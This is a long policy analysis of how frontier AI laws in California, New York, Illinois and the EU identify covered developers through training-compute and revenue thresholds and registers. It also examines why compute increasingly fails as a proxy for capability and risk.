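# The assumption of few, identifiable developers in frontier AI definitions and registers

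## The assumption that frontier AI has few, known developers

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that train them. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such rules, which require companies to assess their models for severe risks, report serious incidents and explain how they manage those risks. The rules apply to only a small group of companies.

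The laws usually identify those companies by a measurable feature, most often the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than by name. Their drafters trusted this feature to pick out the right companies. That choice rests on the assumption that frontier developers are few and well known.

### Terms

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but more precise definitions disagree. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that brought the term into policy debate, defines frontier models as foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does not require danger and includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set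 of tests. Legal terms vary too, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that the American, European and industry terms are not synonyms. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current capability, but in a statute the phrase covers only those that meet the statute's test.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. They give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would therefore take roughly 10,000 such chips running at that speed for a year. A compute threshold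 is the amount of training compute above which a rule covers a model or its developer. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that the EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26.

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers adjusted in training) are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which transfers some of the second model's capability to the first. Both let organisations acquire capabilities without paying for the original training run.

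A register is a government's list of the people, companies or products that must be declared to it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration as a condition of legally taking part in a market, and found it striking that the United States had no register specific to AI. New York has since opened one. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

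The covered set is the group of developers that a rule binds. It can be larger or smaller than the group at the frontier.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Lawmakers who rely on a short list assume that frontier developers are few, that a regulator can identify them, and that the developers covered account for most of the risk the rule targets. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others hold.

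A regulator can keep track of AI developers even if their number grows. The state keeps a record of every car, for example, though there are a great many of them. Hadfield notes that Chinese authorities already run registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots. If AI developers multiplied under a system like that, officials would still know who they were but would have many more to supervise.

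Regulators can fail to identify which developers a law covers even when the company is famous. OpenAI's o-series models, first released in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, and they made large gains in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observed that it was unknown whether any of them had crossed 10^26 FLOP. A regulator applying that threshold would not have known whether the law applied, despite knowing who the developer was. The problem would be worse with a developer that no regulator had heard of.

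Finally, risk can also come from systems outside frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked a narrow drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The white paper deliberately excludes such systems from its definition of frontier AI, on the ground that more targeted law suits them better. That seems reasonable, but it means that even a complete register of frontier developers would not include whoever built that system.

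Not every rule depends on all three claims. In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large models, with a starting threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They set the threshold at the point where government could no longer see what developers were building, and did not claim that danger began there. Such a register requires developers to be identifiable, but it can work for a while without the claim about risk. A law that requires expensive safety work from the developers it covers and nothing from anyone else depends much more on the risk claim.

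### Where the assumption came from

For some years, the amount of compute used in training seemed to settle all three questions. Researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how models improve in a regular way as pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, uses more compute. Strictly, as Heim and Koessler explain, these laws relate compute to a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these links is exact, so compute is a crude proxy for risk, but it was usable. Large training runs were also so expensive that few organisations could attempt them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25. Their estimate assumes a rather optimistic price for renting chips and leaves out staff and any computing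 beyond the final large run.

According to Caputo (2025), pretraining at scale needed scarce chips and a great deal of capital, so regulators could track the companies by tracking those resources. Scaling laws also made it possible to roughly predict what a given training run would produce. Governments could then prepare for the next advance and aim their rules at the large companies best able to bear them, without regulating users.

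Policy at the time fits the account. In July 2023 the Biden administration invited the leaders of seven frontier companies to the White House to make voluntary safety commitments. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, which takes up the white paper's argument, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) expected that frontier models would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing. They concluded that the rules they favoured would probably apply to only a handful of well-resourced companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described frontier training runs as something only a few companies could do, once or twice a year.

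Caputo also argues that the pretraining era is ending, with serious consequences for rules that depend on it. Much of the improvement in models now comes from later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold designed around pretraining captures little of that improvement.

Frontier developers may still be few. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor and worsening test, yet they estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. They also expect the leading companies to change far less quickly than the leading models. In May 2026, Sexton listed seven frontier models from seven developers, two of which (Mistral and DeepSeek) are outside the United States. The number of developers may stay small because frontier work is expensive, even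 after training compute has stopped working as a way to identify them. The number also depends on the definition. A rule that includes developers up to a year behind the leader will cover more of them than one that stops at three months, and the difference grows if followers catch up quickly.

### What lawmakers gain from a short list

A compute test set at the level of the most compute-intensive models leaves out smaller developers without a written exemption, because those models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives this as an argument for compute tests. California's legislature made sparing smaller companies an explicit aim of SB 53, its 2025 frontier law. The statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refer to following the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind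 the frontier".

A short list of developers is also easier for a small agency to oversee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because few firms build frontier systems, the government can see what they are doing without a massive near-term increase in state capacity. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), a little over three months before the state's law takes effect. An office of that size could carefully read seven safety plans, but not three hundred.

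The duties can be demanding. Anderljung and Korinek want developers to spend significant resources looking for dangerous capabilities, with independent experts checking the work. For the riskiest systems, they would have the company make an affirmative case to a regulator that the risk to society is acceptable. A firm that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can be asked to do this, but a university laboratory could not comply. Heim and Koessler state the general rule that, all else equal, the stricter the requirements, the higher and more exclusive the threshold should be. A regulator that has to oversee fifty more developers will therefore need more staff or have to ask less of each developer.

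Researchers disagree somewhat about how these rules affect competition. Anderljung and Korinek worry that heavy duties on the leading developers could concentrate the market further, and they recommend subsidizing smaller players and using antitrust powers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high enough threshold to reduce the pressure towards concentration, because startups fall below it. Both could be right, since the exemption protects firms well below the threshold while the duties above it deter firms that are getting close. To the extent that those duties deter firms, a rule that assumes there are few frontier developers helps keep the number small.

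### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it binds developers who pose little of the risk it targets, and under-inclusive when it misses developers who pose a good deal of it. Heim and Koessler write that a low compute threshold may cover too much and a high one too little, and that the level of risk associated with any given amount of compute is highly uncertain.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. First, computing gets cheaper, so more organisations can afford to cross the threshold, including some far behind the frontier that the drafters did not mean to cover. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $35 million two years later and less than $10 million after six and a half years. Second, better algorithms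 achieve the same capability with less compute, so a capable model can fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt the organisations behind the frontier but miss more of the capable models, and lowering it would do the opposite. Changing the number cannot correct both errors if compute is no longer a reliable measure of capability.

The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls the wider problem "governance misspecification". It arises when incautious drafting or unforeseen technology stops a legal proxy from working as intended, leaving the rule ineffective or counterproductive. Compute thresholds are exposed to this problem at two points, because they use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk.

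Over-inclusion and under-inclusion cause different harms. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, over-inclusion draws scarce official attention away from the risks that most need it and burdens the wider economy. On under-inclusion, the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (September 2024) warned that SB 1047, an earlier California bill aimed at very large models, could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. Under-inclusion is probably harder to notice, because regulators will hear complaints from companies that a rule wrongly covers, but companies it wrongly misses have no reason to come forward.

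California enacted SB 53 a year after that veto. One of its findings is that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed "at that time". The finding includes no measurement for determining when that time has come.

### Signposts

A signpost supplies that kind of measurement. The term comes from assumption-based planning, a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. Planners first identify a plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes. They then ask which of these could plausibly be overturned by events within the period the plan covers. For the vulnerable assumptions, they choose signposts, which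 are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability. Finally, they define shaping actions to influence whether an assumption holds and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates the method with a plan to have dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes dry weather, and a forecast of rain that morning is the signpost. Calling ahead for a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedge.

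A frontier AI rule can go through the same exercise. A signpost for the claim about risk might be that a developer outside the covered set releases a model that matches the covered developers' models from six months earlier on agreed tests of dangerous capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* contains what amounts to a shaping action, making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme so that frontier training stays with known developers. A hedge might be a legal power, drafted in advance, to bring a developer under the rules by name.

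Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. These requirements are hard to meet in AI because much of the raw information about compute, spending and test results comes from companies that stand to gain or lose by it. A result that outsiders can reproduce, such as an open-weight model's score on a public test, is a more reliable signpost than a developer's own estimate of its training compute, although developers can also train towards a public test. The method itself is unproven, and its inventors judged it by whether planners found it useful.

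A vulnerable assumption may still hold. Dewar recalls that a 1987 exercise of this kind found that proposed military doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The planners changed the doctrine to address this openly, and the assumption later became more secure. The assumption that frontier AI is concentrated in a handful of companies could also become more secure.

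## How current laws and registers decide who is covered

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that select developers by training compute and company revenue. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the last amendments brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its thresholds as materially identical to those in the other two states. The European Union also starts from training compute, but its regulator can add models below the threshold and exclude models above it.

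### The American tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its compute test to the model, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The statute's definition of a foundation model requires general output, so a model that could only forecast the weather would probably not be covered, whatever its training compute.

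The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. The count thus includes some of the later-stage training that Caputo thought a threshold designed around pretraining would miss. It does not include the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions, and the state laws do not mention the computing used to produce synthetic training data with another model.

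The statute defines a frontier developer as a person, which can legally mean a company, who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. Because intention counts, the law can cover a company from the first day of a training run, before anyone knows how good the model will be.

The wording also seems to exclude companies that only modify other people's models. Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The result is arguably a frontier model, since the count includes the original run. But the firm itself has used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

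A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. If a big technology company owns a laboratory, the parent's revenue counts toward the threshold, but the revenue of a minority investor without control does not. The threshold includes revenue from outside AI and ignores research spending, valuation and money raised from investors.

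The calendar-year rule also creates a delay. A developer that first earns more than $500 million in 2027 will become large in January 2028, even if it passes $500 million in March 2027.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, by name.

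### Duties on the developer and duties on the model

All frontier developers have a few duties, whatever their revenue. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report with facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

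Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. Illinois delays the framework duty until January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From the same date, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

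Some of these duties apply to the company itself: having a framework and reviewing it each year, protecting whistleblowers, hiring the auditor and, in New York and Illinois, registering. Others, such as the transparency report and incident reporting, apply only when the company has a particular frontier model to report on. Even the framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models. A company can therefore be on the register and still release a model that the safety duties do not cover. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models.

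A company may also keep its status as a frontier developer after it stops training frontier models. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who *has trained* a frontier model, so a company that trained one in 2025 and only smaller models afterwards would keep the status indefinitely, although its revenue would be tested again each year. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", so a company that stopped might no longer be covered there. It is unclear whether the drafters intended the difference.

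Enforcement depends more on a developer's revenue than on the compute it uses. In both New York and Illinois, the main civil penalty applies to large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, and is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the penalty sections provide no fine for it.

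### The European test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies models and gives companies duties based on the models they provide. Article 51 defines a class of general-purpose AI models, roughly the Act's equivalent of foundation models, with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

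Taken alone, that would test how close a model is to the current frontier. Applying the test to every new model would be laborious, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards the total. The EU count is therefore somewhat broader than the American one, and the EU threshold is ten times lower.

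Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the recitals, providers can know this before training ends because they have to allocate computing capacity in advance. With its notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

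If the Commission learns of a model that a provider failed to notify it about, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of users. Another criterion is high market impact, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment.

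None of the three American states has an equivalent power. New York's office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and can consider further reporting requirements, but the Act gives it no procedure for naming a developer below the compute or revenue threshold.

The European classification does not depend on revenue. Every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether a start-up or one of the world's largest companies, must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. A provider with three such models has these duties for each. The Act's definition of a provider also expressly includes public authorities.

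### Five invented cases

The table below applies both systems to five invented cases. In each case, the model is general-purpose, its developer trained it from scratch, and users in the three states and the EU can obtain it. The large lab earns several billion dollars a year, and the state institute is a government body.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A large lab with a model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Large frontier developer with a frontier model. All duties apply. | Presumed systemic risk. The lab must notify. |
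| The same lab's newer, better model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP | The lab is still a large frontier developer because of its earlier model. The new model is not a frontier model, so it needs no transparency report or incident reports. | Presumed systemic risk. The lab must notify this model too. |
| A start-up with no revenue, $2 billion of research spending and a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer, but not a large one. It owes a basic transparency report and incident reports. It needs no framework and does not register. | Presumed systemic risk, with the same duties as the large lab. |
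| A foreign lab with an open-weight model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Outside all three laws. | Presumed systemic risk. Open release does not remove the duties. |
| A state institute with no revenue and a model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Outside New York's and Illinois's laws. Unclear in California, and not a large developer there in any case. | Presumed systemic risk, unless an exclusion such as the one for scientific research applies. |

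The EU's presumption covers all five models, while the state laws apply in full only to the first. Much of the gap comes from the EU's lower threshold, and the foreign lab would be outside the state laws even if it moved to San Francisco. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the three laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so being foreign would not by itself exempt the lab.

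The second row depends on how the lab built the newer model. If the lab had continued training the old model, the original 3 × 10^26 operations would count towards the new one and every duty would return. So two equally capable models from the same company can have different legal status because one is a modification and the other was trained from scratch. An outsider often would not know which is which.

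If a company with annual sales above $500 million acquired control of the start-up, the two would be affiliates and the start-up would become a large frontier developer, even if it trained no new models.

The state institute falls outside the New York and Illinois laws because of how they define "person". Both definitions list individuals, companies and similar bodies, and end with "any other nongovernmental organization". A government agency is therefore not a person under either law and cannot be a frontier developer. Whether a state-owned corporation is covered is less certain, because "corporation" is on the list but the word "other" implies that everything listed is nongovernmental. California's definitions do not include the word "nongovernmental". An institute without revenue or affiliates could never pass the $500 million test, so California's law would subject it to the basic tier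 of duties at most.

### How the registers fill up

The American tests depend on a developer's training compute and revenue, which a private company may never publish. New York relies on developers to assess whether they are covered and identify themselves. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the state's financial regulator, opened an online portal for this on 10 November 2026.

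The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the law that creates the register, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and its owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former owners from the past five years, while a publicly traded company need only list holders of 50% or more. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. Registered companies share the cost of running the scheme pro rata.

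The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, after a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company that prefers to stay off the list, but other pressures might. Operating unregistered is unlawful, and the larger civil penalties could also apply. EconoTimes reported that, a week after the portal opened, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act. The fee arrangement may also help a little, because if registered companies split the costs, each has some reason to point out a competitor that has not registered.

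The penalty clause has a small drafting error. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure, but the Act defines large *developers*, not large frontier models. Illinois copied the phrase. A court would probably work out what the legislatures meant.

The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, which may not include every developer the law covers. A company might be missing because it trained with less than 10^26 operations, because its revenue was too low, because it misjudged whether it was covered, or because it chose not to file, and the list does not show which reason applies. The Act contains no procedure for finding developers that do not file. Illinois has almost the same register, with annual renewal, and requires disclosure statements from January 2027, a year before its framework duty begins. California's SB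 53 creates no such register, so the nearest equivalent there is the frameworks that companies post on their own websites.

These records will also be in separate offices. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

### Who has officially been named

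So far the state laws have produced no official list of covered companies. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the RAISE Act nor the state's announcement of the portal identifies a covered company or product. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register. That is very likely right, but it is the reporter's description, not an official determination. The public can learn something from New York's first list only after the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

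Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list, which the Commission does not appear to have published yet.

Governments have named companies when the companies volunteered. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) names six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

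Membership of a list like this depends on who is invited and who accepts. It requires no threshold, so nobody has to estimate a company's training compute to know whether it is listed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023, but only four of these seven are among the six. Nvidia, best known for making chips, joined the earlier commitments in a second round that September. Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek, the two foreign developers on Sexton's list of May 2026, is among the six.

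The EU also has a list of signatories. In August 2025 the Commission published the names of companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. This list does not show which companies are covered for having a model above 10^25 FLOP. Several signatories are small firms that almost certainly do not have one, while Meta declined to sign although, by its own figures, its Llama 3.1 405B model had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

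### The case for registration

The registers in New York and Illinois are modest, but Hadfield makes a more ambitious case for registration. She regards it as basic legal infrastructure, which a state needs before it can decide what other rules to make. She borrows the idea of "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott: early states mapped land and imposed surnames because they could not tax people and property they could not identify. Modern states register companies, professionals and certain products, including cars, medical devices, pesticides and individual securities offerings. For each of these products, Hadfield argues, registration is a critical step towards oversight.

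AI did not obviously need its own register when it consisted of narrow tools inside the products of known businesses, such as a bank's system for judging loan applications. General-purpose models changed this because their uses have no clear limit and scientists cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. Much of the relevant knowledge is also secret, and while regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, they cannot rebuild a frontier model to see how it works.

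The registry that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed would record models as well as companies. Developers would disclose a model's training compute, its number of parameters, the amount, nature and sources of its training data, the tests they had run, and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. Only the government would see these disclosures. Developers would not have to pass any test or meet any standard, but they would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent disclosure. The staff who read the filings would build the expertise a future regulator would need.

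Hadfield would also make commercial buyers responsible for checking that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. This deals with developers who don't come forward better than a daily fine does, because an unregistered model would be hard to sell. Foreign developers would face the same pressure. If a model proved dangerous, the government could suspend its registration, and lawful buyers would have to stop using it.

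The last step is the least secure. Hadfield says buyers might need a technical way to check a model's status continuously, perhaps each time their software calls it. She leaves open whether the check should apply to a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it internally. Suspension would work best on models that a developer hosts on its own servers. A company that already has the weights can keep running them, and the authorities may have no way of noticing.

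The law requires New York's register to include information about the company and its owners, but not a list of models or the amount of compute used to train them. The office may ask for more information. Buyers have no duty to check anything.

The registration requirement also leaves out smaller developers, for whom the argument for registration is strongest. Heim and Koessler's rule was that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, which implies that a light requirement can have a lower one. A confidential form takes a developer little effort, and including a few harmless developers by mistake would do little damage. Yet New York and Illinois require only large frontier developers to register, and officials could most easily have named those companies without registration. The invented start-up with the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model does not have to register with either state. New York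 may first hear from it through an incident report, unless someone in the office comes across the transparency report on its website.

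## Where training-compute and company-size tests pick the wrong developers

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer that also gives data on how Anthropic's models have improved. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, discussed it on X the same day. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's post, the models under the threshold include some that advanced the frontier and some that used considerably less than 10^26 operations.

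The claim covers most of the year's models, without naming them. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that several models in the smaller Opus line fell below it. backslashN reports that McCandlish said in a reply on X that the totals include post-training, meaning everything after pretraining. This detail is second-hand, but it matters because the state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Anthropic had left them out, some of these models might have crossed the legal threshold.

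Outsiders had mostly guessed too high. Nesov had put one generation of Opus at about 3 × 10^26 operations and, after the disclosure, considered a figure four times lower, which would be below the threshold. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He may be right about the largest models. There had been a hint of lower figures in early 2025, when Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Willison (2025) reproduces the note.

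Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer under the state laws, because a single model above 10^26 is enough and "most" implies that at least one exceeded it. For its models below the threshold, however, Anthropic has no model-specific duties, though it may choose to meet them.

A company that used Anthropic's methods but always stopped training at 8 × 10^25 operations could produce models that match some of the year's frontier releases. However much it earned, it would not be a frontier developer in any of the three states, so it would have nothing to register, publish or report there. It would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, though. Few companies may be able to match frontier models with so little compute at present, since Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

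California's legislature amended SB 53 to exclude foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

### Why training compute predicts less than it did

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which a compute threshold would not measure. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the work of finding them, even if training runs stay about the same size.

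In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

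These models owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning, which can produce large gains for relatively little compute. They also improve when they have longer to work on a question and so use more inference compute, the computing done while answering. A model may be able to solve a much harder problem in ten hours than in ten seconds, though its training compute is the same in both cases. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together, each doing part of a larger task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one big model just because each member took less compute to train.

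A test could instead measure what training achieved. Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs use pretraining loss to help decide when to slow down. Loss, or prediction error, is more informative than a count of operations because it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm, even if compute stays constant. However, Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a legal test based on it would miss the gains from that stage. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

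### What to count

Even a perfect proxy is of little use if people cannot agree on how to calculate it. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining accounted for about 99% of a model's training compute, so developers could count pretraining and ignore the rest. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20%, and many expected its share to grow.

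California's definition counts post-training too, but it leaves several questions open.

Large training runs often fail partway through, and the developer restarts them from an earlier saved copy. Suppose a run needs 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and failures force the developer to repeat a tenth of the work. The machines then perform 1.045 × 10^26 operations, but only 9.5 × 10^25 contribute to the finished model. The model exceeds the 10^26 threshold only if the repeated work counts. It is similarly unclear whether to count computing used on an experimental training technique that achieves nothing. Whether computing used for synthetic data counts is also open to dispute under the state laws, though not in the EU.

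A developer's compute total also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits. According to Nesov, 8-bit operations run about twice as fast on older chips and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. California's definition counts "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for precision, so a developer that switched to 8-bit training could double or quadruple its total under the law while using the same chips for the same number of weeks.

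Continual learning would make training-compute tests harder to apply. Developers now mostly finish training a model before they release it. If models begin to learn from their work after release, it may be hard to say where training stops. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it processes. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processed a trillion tokens a day would perform 2 × 10^23 operations daily. If all of that counted as training, heavy use alone would bring the model to the 10^26 threshold in 500 days. If none of it counted, a model could become much more capable after release without moving any closer to the threshold.

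Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a model above the threshold might discover a better design for AI models, which its developer could then use to train a powerful successor with very little compute. Should the successor inherit its predecessor's legal status? What if human researchers did half the work, or the successor designed a third model?

A legislature can answer all of these questions, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, but its answers have to be precise, and the techniques keep changing. States may also give different answers, so that the law covers a model in one state but not in another. Developers have an incentive to choose a counting method that keeps them under the threshold. Regulators who suspect this may have to audit training runs just to find out whether the law applies.

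### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler anticipated much of this criticism in 2024. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that its practical advantages are hard to find together in any other measure. It is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts and calculate without testing the model. Outsiders can in principle check it against records of chip use. It is also hard to reduce without losing some capability, at least for a developer already using the best methods it knows. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then help determine which precautions their developers must take.

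The obvious alternative is to test for dangerous capabilities, but these may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if the law covers a developer only when it finds something dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look. Although they criticize compute thresholds, they concede that nobody has devised a better proxy based on a model's properties.

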